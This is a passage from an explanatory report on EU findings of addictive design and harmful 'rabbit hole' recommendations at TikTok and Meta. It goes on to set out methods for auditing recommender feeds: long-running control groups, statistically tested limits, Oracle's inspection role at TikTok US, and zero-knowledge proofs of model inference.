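Meta replied that the findings overlook its Teen Accounts, which let parents block Instagram at night and limit use to 15 minutes a day (Duffy, *Facebook and Instagram’s ‘addictive design’ may violate European law, EU Commission finds*). A month earlier, researchers at New York University and Northeastern University had found that 66% of Instagram's youth safety tools did not work or were too hard for a young person to find. They also criticised its time reminders as easy to dismiss. Meta said the reminders were working as intended,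 since they leave the decision to the teenager unless parents set a strict limit.

Meta and the Commission therefore judge the same tool by different standards. A reminder that every teenager sees and dismisses would meet Meta's standard but not the Commission's, which requires a meaningful reduction in use. Neither the Commission's announcement nor Meta's reply includes a figure for how much the reminders reduce use.

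### Night use and frequent opening

The Commission names two indicators of compulsive use that TikTok disregarded: the time minors spend on the app at night and how often users open it. Total viewing time doesn't distinguish someone who enjoys watching for hours from someone who wants to stop and can't. Someone who opens the app 60 times a day for a minute each time spends as long on it as someone who watches for an hour after dinner, but the first pattern looks more like a compulsion. Night use matters because it may cause minors to lose sleep.

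Both indicators also have innocent explanations. Teenagers stay up late on holiday, and they may open the app to answer a friend. Notifications prompt people to open it too, but they are part of the design under investigation, so an auditor should count those openings separately rather than exclude them.

An EU spokesperson claimed that TikTok was by far the most-used platform after midnight among 13- to 18-year-olds, according to Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026). TikTok's overall popularity may partly explain this. If 80% of teenagers use one app and 40% use another, and a tenth of each app's users are on it after midnight, the first app has twice as many night users even though its users are no more likely to be on it at that hour.

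A regulator could turn either indicator into a limit. For example, it could require that at most 5% of accounts registered to under-16s spend more than half an hour on the app between midnight and 5 a.m. on a school night. TikTok could check this from its own records, and outsiders could estimate it from donated data, which include the time of each view. TikTok could meet the limit as intended by closing the app to teenagers at midnight, or it could game the limit by misclassifying some of them as adults.

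A breach of such a limit wouldn't show that the design had caused the night use, because some teenagers would stay up anyway. To test whether it had, TikTok could turn off infinite scroll for a random group of users and compare their night use with everyone else's.

### How a feed narrows

The November findings concern the videos themselves. The more a person interacts with one type of video, the more of it TikTok recommends. The European Commission considers this harmful when the videos are about subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image.

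Suppose 5% of the videos in a feed are sad, and a viewer watches each sad video for 20 seconds and every other video for 10. In a session of 100 videos, the 5 sad ones get 100 seconds and the other 95 get 950, so sad videos account for 9.5% of viewing time. If the feed fills the next session in proportion to viewing time, 9.5% of its videos will be sad. If the viewer's habits stay the same, the share rises to 17%, 30%, 46% and 63% over the following four sessions.

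The viewer's habits don't change between the first session and the last. They spend more time on sad videos only because the feed offers more of them, but TikTok would record this as a growing interest. The share of sad videos in the feed rises faster if the videos also lower the viewer's mood and make them watch for longer. It stops rising if the viewer gets bored and watches sad videos for no longer than others.

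A real feed may not follow viewing time this closely. In Amnesty International's replay test, the share of sad videos grew somewhat faster than in the first step of this example, but the gaming-focused test accounts still received many videos on other subjects.

TikTok has tools that should interrupt the loop, but Commission officials told reporters that its "dispersion" techniques for varying the feed are ineffective, that refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and that tapping "not interested" stops working after a while (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*). The Commission says this happens because the algorithm gives viewing time more weight than what users choose (Society for Computers & Law, *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny*).

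In the example, suppose one tap on "not interested" lowers the share of sad videos from 46% to 30%. If the viewer still watches the remaining sad videos twice as long as other videos, the share returns to 46% one session later. Spacing the videos out also has limits, because a rule that never shows two sad videos in a row still allows every second video to be sad.

TikTok may already have better evidence on its safeguards. Martin describes a Bloomberg report on an internal TikTok review. The review found that the company had left a control group of about 10% of its users without changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included Chase Nasca, who died by suicide in February 2022, aged 16, after watching many videos about sadness and suicide on TikTok. Comparing this group with other users could show how much the changes reduced repeated exposure, which TikTok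 and the Commission now dispute, but making that comparison meant leaving children without a protection TikTok had already built.

### When watching doesn't mean wanting

Viewing time is a reasonable sign of interest in cooking or football, but someone who lingers on a video about weight loss may be comparing their body with the one on the screen, looking for help, or feeling too low to swipe away. Suppose 80% of people who finish a cooking video want more like it, but only 30% of people who finish a diet video do. A system that counts finished videos as interest treats the two groups alike, so it is wrong about 20% of the first group and 70% of the second.

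The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on explicit preferences, stop using viewing time as a signal, make its controls easier to find, and test the algorithm regularly. According to mitk.am's *ԵՄ-ն մեղադրում է TikTok-ին «ճագարի անցքեր» ստեղծող ալգորիթմ մշակելու մեջ* (2026), one official said that tapping "not interested" must have a real effect and that the feed should not return to its old recommendations afterwards.

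These changes would help people who know what they want to avoid. But stated preferences can also be a poor guide to what is good for someone, since a person with an eating disorder may sincerely ask for more diet videos. If TikTok dropped viewing time but kept likes, the loop could continue through likes, which the Commission says the system also misreads. The feed would probably narrow more slowly, since people press like on far fewer videos than they watch.

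The DSA already gives users the option of a feed without personalisation, but only 0.2% of TikTok's users choose it, according to an official cited by Politico and reported in Infobae's *La Unión Europea acusó a TikTok de empujar a sus usuarios* (2026). With 170 million users in the EU, that would be about 340,000 people. People may like personalised recommendations, or few may know about the alternative. Either way, an optional feed does little for users already hooked on the personalised one.

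TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users "direct and intuitive control", according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*.

### How strong is the evidence of harm?

For the November findings, officials analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They also had TikTok's internal documents and data. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips, because their complaint is about repetition. One official told reporters that the tests "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm".

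That remark supports judging a feed by what it shows. But the officials keep their test methods secret so that platforms can't game them, which also prevents independent researchers from repeating the tests. An expert panel bound by confidentiality could check the methods without revealing them to platforms.

A sample of videos can show that a feed is repetitive, but the Commission needs evidence about viewers to show that the repetition made anyone ill. It says repeated exposure may increase anxiety, lower self-esteem and worsen existing eating disorders, but its announcements don't identify the studies behind this claim. Outsiders would need the full findings to weigh the evidence, and the Commission had not published the full February findings by March. An official told reporters that the inquiry focused on mental health instead of radicalisation because the evidence on mental health was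 strongest.

The DSA covers "actual or foreseeable" negative effects, so the Commission can succeed by showing that TikTok failed to assess and reduce a foreseeable risk, without proving that it harmed a particular teenager. Martin reports that TikTok's own risk assessments had identified some of the problems, which makes it harder for the company to call them unforeseeable. However, countermeasures must be proportionate, and TikTok could argue that a costly redesign is disproportionate if nobody has shown that it would help.

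### Can anyone test for "addictive design"?

Isola notes that the term has no precise definition and says it best describes a whole service whose features, data and algorithms together keep people engaged. By that account, an auditor can't judge an app by one feature alone.

The DSA doesn't define the term either, or mention infinite scroll or autoplay. Julian Morgan argues in Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) that this weakens the legal basis for the findings. An authority may penalize a company only under rules clear enough for it to foresee what they require, and he doubts Meta could have inferred from a general duty to reduce risks that it had to turn off autoplay.

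The objection is weaker when the users are children. In July 2025 the Commission issued guidelines on protecting minors that call for platforms to turn autoplay off by default and not to expose minors to endless scrolling. *Just One More Video…* notes that the guidelines only encourage platforms to extend these protections to adults. Meta and TikTok could still say that they had no such notice for adult users, or for anyone before July 2025.

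The changes that the Commission wants also differ in how easily an outsider could check them.

| Change sought | Possible check |
|---|---|
| Autoplay off by default (Meta) | Open new accounts and look |
| Viewing time no longer a signal (TikTok) | Compare test accounts that differ only in viewing time |
| Effective screen-time breaks (both) | Compare use with and without the breaks, using company records |
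| A "less engagement-oriented" recommender (Meta) | No agreed measure |

A company could claim to have met the last demand by reducing the weight of predicted comments by 1%. The Commission would need to specify how much less engagement-oriented the feed must be, or which outcome should improve.

### Whether a regulator should prescribe design

Rules about features are quick to check, and a company that earns money from viewing time has little reason to choose a remedy that reduces it. But a banned feature is only a proxy for compulsive use. TikTok could replace infinite scroll with a large "more videos" button after every 50 videos, and users might tap it without thinking. If the button didn't reduce night use, a limit on night use would reveal the problem and leave the company free to find a better design. The Commission presents its changes as examples, so it may accept other solutions.

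Morgan agrees that action against these features is overdue, but he sees the findings mainly as opening offers in a negotiation. A company can volunteer changes and avoid years in court, and the Commission gets a new design without proving that the law required it. He would prefer general guidelines, drafted after public consultation. The Commission has settled other cases through negotiation. TikTok ended an inquiry into its advertising transparency with binding commitments in December 2025. Meta promised simpler reporting of illegal content about a year after the Commission's preliminary findings on the subject, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content*.

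New legislation could partly answer the objection about foreseeability. The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed on 17 September 2026, would require services to avoid addictive design for minors and to protect their sleep and school time, according to the National Law Review's *European Commission Unveils Proposal for EU KIDS Act*. It would also forbid platforms to rely solely on engagement signals when recommending content to children. Officials say the TikTok investigation inspired this rule. Because of the word "solely", a feed that gave engagement 99% of the weight and survey answers 1% might still comply. The European Parliament and the Council still have to examine and adopt the proposal.

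### The legal position in December 2026

As of early December 2026, all three sets of findings are preliminary, so neither company has yet been ordered to change its design. Each may inspect the Commission's evidence and reply in writing, and the Commission must consult the European Board for Digital Services. The Commission can then drop the accusations, accept commitments from the company, or decide that it broke the law and fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. For Meta, that could exceed $12 billion. By Politico's count, the Commission has five times accused TikTok of breaking EU rules without fining it.

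The case against X took about 17 months from preliminary findings to a decision. At that pace, the Commission would decide on TikTok's addictive design in July 2027, on Facebook and Instagram in December 2027 and on TikTok's rabbit holes in April 2028. Any appeals would come after that. The Commission is also investigating whether Facebook's and Instagram's recommenders draw minors into rabbit holes, but has not announced findings on this.

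## Standing checks: control groups, numerical limits, inspection and cryptographic proof

The Commission's findings describe TikTok's and Meta's feeds at the time of its investigations, but both companies keep changing their feeds, so someone has to keep checking whether they stay within agreed limits. A company can keep some users on an older feed as a control group. Outsiders can test the feed against a numerical limit, a trusted firm can inspect the system from inside, and cryptography can prove which model produced a ranking. Many platforms already run control groups, mostly in private, and Oracle has an inspection role at TikTok's US business. Numerical limits and cryptographic proof exist mainly in research papers.

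### A year on the old feed

Large platforms may run thousands of experiments a year, many lasting only days or weeks, and make dozens or hundreds of changes to their ranking. *Better Feeds*, a 2025 report by Moehring, Cooper and colleagues for the Knight-Georgetown Institute, recommends that platforms measure the combined effect of these changes. Each year, a platform would freeze the feed's design for a new control group for at least 12 months. It would then compare this group with everyone else on how many people still used the platform after one, six and 12 months, what they said in surveys, and measures of harms such as conflict. The platform would publish the totals, and an outside auditor would check the experiment every year.

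The comparison has to run for a long time because an effect can reverse. Suppose a platform starts sending more notifications. An extra 1% of users leave each month, but those who stay watch 5% more. After two weeks, total viewing is about 4.5% higher than in the control group, so a company that stopped the test there would keep the change. After five months the departures have cancelled the gain, and after a year total viewing is 7% lower. A short test could also lead a company to discard a good change, because one that makes people more satisfied in the long run may reduce daily use at first.

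Independent researchers can rarely wait that long. Northwestern University described an experiment with three working feeds on the social network Bluesky that ran for two months, which the researchers name as a limitation. They found that engagement ranking affected what people saw more reliably than how they behaved, but behaviour may take longer to change.

Companies have chosen to keep control groups for years. Meta has shared results from a nine-year experiment that withheld advertisements from some users. Twitter has shared results from a group without personalised feeds, which it used for the study of political amplification mentioned earlier.

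Twitter's control group measured the effect of personalised ranking as a whole, whereas the one that Moehring and colleagues propose would measure only a year's changes. If Facebook had frozen its feed for a control group in January 2019, both groups would have had the ranking that gave a long comment 30 points. Comparing them would not have shown the effect of that ranking unless Facebook had then changed it. A second control group with a chronological feed would make it possible to measure the effect of the ranking as a whole.

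A platform with hundreds of millions of users needs only a small fraction of them in the control group. Moehring and colleagues suggest a group large enough to detect differences of one percentage point, which oversamples minors and the most active 1% or 0.1% of users. Running an old feed alongside the current one is a larger burden, because engineers have to keep retraining the old feed's models on new data. Otherwise the old feed will get worse and make the current one look good by comparison. A company could also neglect the old feed on purpose, so the auditor would need to examine both feeds.

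Surveys can mislead here even if both feeds work properly. Suppose each group starts with 1,000 users, 700 of them satisfied. If 200 dissatisfied users abandon the current feed, a survey of the remaining users finds 700 out of 800 satisfied, or 88%, while the control group still scores 70%. The current feed looks better because it drove dissatisfied users away, so the auditor has to count them too.

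The most serious objection is ethical, since a control group may miss out on new protections, as TikTok's did. Moehring and colleagues would let a platform give both groups any change meant purely to prevent direct and immediate harm, as long as it doesn't also raise engagement or revenue. But the experiment then can't test whether that change works.

Companies also have legal reasons to avoid publishing such results. Piccardi and colleagues write that concerns about lawsuits and revenue limit what platforms are willing to test. If a company published a finding that a year of changes had made teenagers less happy, plaintiffs could use it as evidence in the next trial, so few companies are likely to publish one voluntarily.

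### A limit that outsiders can test

A control group can show which of two feeds is better, but not whether either is acceptable. To judge that, somebody has to set a limit, such as "users may regret at most 10% of recommendations", and measure the feed against it.

Small changes take large samples to detect. Suppose auditors ask one group of users about their recommendations in March and another in April, and want to notice if the share they regret rises from 10% to 11%. The number of ratings they need from each group is

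n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is 0.10 and p₂ is 0.11. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of catching a real rise. The result is about 14,700 ratings per group. Detecting a rise of half a percentage point would take nearly four times as many.

The formula assumes the ratings are independent, but ratings by the same person resemble each other because some people regret a lot of what they watch and others very little. If each person rates m recommendations and the correlation between two ratings by the same person is ρ, the auditors have to multiply the required number of ratings by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 ratings per person and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95, so the auditors need about 28,700 ratings from roughly 1,440 people in each group.

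One such group costs about $14,400 at the 2023 Twitter audit's rate of $10 per person, and a new one every week costs about $750,000 a year. A large platform could easily afford this, but few university teams could. Weekly testing with a 5% risk of a false alarm per test would also lead auditors to report two or three changes a year that had not happened. Reducing that risk to 0.1% raises the number of independent ratings needed from 14,700 to about 32,000.

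Choosing the limit is a political and legal problem. A US law against recommending some kind of lawful but harmful content would probably conflict with free speech protections. *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media* (Cen, Mądry and Shah, 2023) therefore proposes a limit that differs for each user. The ranked feed must contain similar information to a baseline the user has agreed to, such as posts from accounts the user follows.

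The auditor gives the platform a set of real or simulated users and receives both feeds for each of them, without seeing the code or needing personal data. The auditor then estimates the mix of content in each feed and tests whether the two mixes differ by more than chance. In the simplest case, the auditor looks only at the share of political posts and calculates

(ranked share − baseline share)² / [baseline share × (1 − baseline share)]

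The feed fails if the result is above 2c/m, where m is the number of posts in each feed and c depends on the accepted risk of a false alarm. For a risk of 1%, c is 6.63, so with 100 posts the threshold is 0.133. If political posts make up 20% of the baseline and 30% of the ranked feed, the result is 0.0625 and the feed passes. At 40%, it is 0.25 and the feed fails. (The full test repeats the calculation with the ranked share in the denominator, which gives the same verdicts here.)

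With 1,000 posts in each feed, the threshold falls to 0.0133, and the feed with 30% political posts fails too. A regulator using this test would have to set the number of posts in advance, because the same feed can pass or fail depending on how many posts the auditor collects.

Cen and colleagues prove that the test keeps false alarms below the chosen rate when feeds are long, and that a platform can pass it without losing much revenue. The proofs assume that the posts in a feed are independent of each other, which is not true of real feeds. X, for example, marks down repeated posts by one author. *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing* (2022) criticises the earlier papers on which the method builds because they test for effects on a hypothetical "most gullible" user. This user may be more gullible than any real person, so the auditor would report too many violations.

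The baseline can also be a poor standard. A feed full of conspiracy theories will pass if the user follows accounts that spread them. Cen and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend adding other rules.

A platform can try to game any limit. If it knows which simulated users the auditor will submit in Cen and colleagues' test, it can run the test itself beforehand and be certain of passing. This helps an honest company comply, but a dishonest one could give those users a good feed and everyone else a bad one. To prevent this, the auditor would have to use new, secret test users every time.

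A company could game the 10% limit on regret by asking people straight after a funny video or by rewording the question. It could also meet the limit on average while a small group of users regret most of their recommendations. If 5% of users regret 60% of their recommendations and everyone else regrets 7%, the overall figure is 9.65%. Outsiders should therefore choose the questions and the people who answer them, and publish separate results for minors and the heaviest users.

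### Oracle's role at TikTok's US business

Outside tests can show that a feed has crossed a limit but seldom why. An inspector with access to the company's systems could find the cause, and TikTok's US business has appointed one. A 2024 US law was meant to stop the Chinese government from manipulating what Americans see on TikTok, then owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Fortune (2025) reported that American officials had warned that such manipulation would be hard to detect. In January 2026 ByteDance licensed its recommendation algorithm to TikTok USDS, the joint venture that now owns TikTok's US operations.

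The venture will retrain, test and update the algorithm on US users' data and keep it in Oracle's US cloud, according to an announcement on the website of Silver Lake, one of the investors. The venture will also continuously review the source code, "assisted by" Oracle as its "Trusted Security Partner". Oracle's role sounded larger while the deal was being prepared, when a White House official cited in TechRepublic's *Inside Oracle’s Bid to Secure TikTok and Capture the AI Market* said that Oracle itself would retrain the algorithm and review the code, in cooperation with the government.

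The public therefore can't tell whether Oracle inspects the algorithm or helps the venture inspect itself. In a letter of 29 May, Senator Edward Markey (2026) asked Oracle whether its employees would review the code, whether they would check the retraining, and whether the retraining would cover the core recommendation algorithm. He complained that Oracle had refused his staff's repeated requests for a briefing and asked for written answers by 18 June.

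The published mandate is mostly about security. Outside cybersecurity experts audit the venture's privacy programme, according to iClarified (2026). ComplexDiscovery, a trade publication, mentions commitments that follow the security standards of NIST, the US standards agency. ITPro's *Oracle to act as US data auditor for TikTok* describes an earlier agreement for Oracle to audit how TikTok managed US users' data. None of these descriptions includes a limit on what the feed may show or a duty to publish what it showed. The venture keeps control of content policy. Oracle could therefore correctly report no foreign interference even if the feed was showing a 13-year-old hundreds of sad videos.

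Code review is also a weak test for manipulation. Markey doubts that reviewers would catch malicious code hidden in an urgent security patch. Someone could also promote a political cause by changing the model's training data instead of its code. Reviewers could look for this by running the same simulated users through the original and retrained models and comparing the political content of their feeds. Because this test measures outcomes, it would also help detect harms unrelated to China.

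Oracle lacks an auditor's usual independence. It sells cloud services to TikTok, and TechRepublic reported that Oracle belonged to the investor group that was to control the venture. The EU's rules for DSA auditors would probably disqualify a firm in this position.

Inspection needs permanent staff, because a review of last month's system doesn't cover this month's. Its advantage is that an inspector can see trade secrets and personal data without publishing them. A firm that hosts the algorithm could also compare the running code with a published version, which outsiders can't do for X. But the public would have to trust the result without being able to check it, so the inspector would need to be independent and report regularly on what it had tested.

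### Proving which model ranked a post

Cryptography can replace some of this trust with a mathematical check. The company first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint calculated from the model's weights that would change if the weights changed. Weights here are the numbers a model learns in training, not the ones X assigns to replies and likes. When the model scores a post, the company also produces a proof that the fingerprinted model gives that score for that input. Anyone can check the proof, and if it is a zero-knowledge proof, they can do so without seeing the weights.

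A short proof can verify a long calculation because the prover turns the calculation into equations between polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree 100 can agree at no more than 100 points. If the checker picks a point at random from about two billion, a false equation has at most a one in 20 million chance of passing. Real systems combine many such checks and use larger sets of points.

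Fortune (2023) reported that Daniel Kang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, demonstrated the idea on Twitter's ranking model in April 2023. Twitter had just published its code but not the model's weights. *ZKML*, a paper from Kang's group (Chen, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, 2024), reports that producing one proof took 359 seconds on a server with 32 processor threads and 256 GB of memory. Checking it took 22 milliseconds, and the proof was under 7 kilobytes. The test showed that a proof was possible and how much time and computing resources it would take, but it did not show that Twitter's servers had ranked anyone's feed honestly.

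The proof appears to cover the score of a single post, judging by the number of operations in the model. Proving the scores of 500 candidate posts one by one would take the same server about two days, while users expect a feed within a second.

Proving has since become much faster. *ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) reports that Kang's group cut the time for GPT-2, a small language model, from 3,601 to 599 seconds on the same hardware. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that proves the output of a 32-billion-parameter model on a single graphics processor, and compares it with FlashProve, a system from the AI company Anthropic. In the table, a token is a word or part of a word.

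| System | Model | Input or text covered | Proving time | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZKML, 2024 | Twitter's ranking model, 48 million parameters | One input | 359 seconds | Yes |
| ZKTorch, 2025 | Llama 2, 7 billion | 1 token | 2,646 seconds | Yes |
| FlashProve, 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion | 1,024 tokens | About 9 seconds each, in batches | Yes |
| Sable, 2026 | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | No |

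The first two systems ran on ordinary processors and the last two on graphics processors, so better hardware accounts for part of the gain. The newer figures also come from language models, so they don't give today's cost for Twitter's ranker. They may be a better guide to a recommender like Kuaishou's OneRec, which works much like a language model.

Sable's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long to produce as the text itself, and a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents. That is too much for every visit to a free app, but a platform could prove a random sample of feeds. It would publish a fingerprint of every feed it served, and an auditor would then choose which ones it had to prove. If the company had secretly used another model for 1% of feeds, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them, and the company couldn't produce a valid proof for it. If a proof cost 50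 times as much as ranking the feed, proving one feed in 1,000 would add 5% to the computing bill.

Faster methods give weaker assurance or require more trust. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports committing to a whole calculation in 5.8 milliseconds, while an older system needed 388 seconds for a full proof. But the company then reveals some of the model's weights and internal values to the checker. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) also discusses secure chips that certify which program they are running. The chips are fast, but users have to trust the manufacturer.

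Trade secrets are a problem for Sable too. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of its proofs would leak the weights of a private model, so he recommends Sable for models whose weights are already public. Proofs also require exact whole-number arithmetic, whereas companies normally run models with rounding that varies between machines. The whole-number version of the 32-billion-parameter model chose the same next token as the original only 86.3% of the time. To use the proofs, a platform would have to serve the whole-number version of its model, whose recommendations might differ from the original's.

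A proof can also be valid when its inputs are false. If X gave the model an altered viewing history for a user, the proof would correctly show what the model did with the altered history. If a filter removed a post before ranking, the post would not appear in the proof. Chen, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues accept that such proofs need other safeguards, such as trusted databases.

Correct execution also doesn't make the objective a good one. In 2018 Facebook could have proved that it gave 30 points to every significant comment, and the proof would have been just as valid when the comment was an insult. A company could prove that it computed every ranking correctly for a year while its feed made users more miserable each month.

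Proofs are more useful for detecting such failures when they cover test results. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues) describes how a company can prove that a private model achieved a stated result on a set of data. For example, an auditor could supply 10,000 simulated viewing histories of teenagers, and the company could prove that videos promoting extreme dieting made up at most 1% of those its model ranked first. They would have to agree on which videos count, and the auditor would need new histories for each test.

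### Tracing a rise in regret

Different people would have to run these checks, and privacy or trade secrets restrict each of them.

| Check | Who could run it | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Control group | The company, with an outside auditor | Outsiders see totals, so they can't look for harm in a small group that the company left out |
| Numerical limit | Researchers or a regulator | Companies may cap the number of test users, because unlimited tests could reveal the algorithm |
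| Inspection | A regulator or an independent firm bound to confidentiality | The public sees the conclusion but not the evidence |
| Cryptographic proof | The company produces it and anyone can check it | Outsiders can't see the weights or other people's viewing histories |

Suppose a platform uses all four, and outside surveys find that regretted recommendations rose from 10% to 11% in April. The auditors would first look at the control group, whose feed kept its old design. If regret rose there by the same amount, the likely cause is new content or a change in the users. If it stayed at 10% there, the company's changes are probably responsible.

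The published fingerprints would then show when the company changed something. A fingerprint of the whole model would be little help because every retraining changes it. A separate fingerprint of the ranking weights and filters would change only when staff altered them. If published daily, these fingerprints could have alerted the researchers who worked with Meta in 2020 that the ranked feed was changing during their experiment, though they would not have shown how it was changing.

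An inspector could find out what the company had changed on those dates. The company could then reverse each change for a different random group of users, and the auditors could survey those groups to see in which ones regret fell back to 10%.
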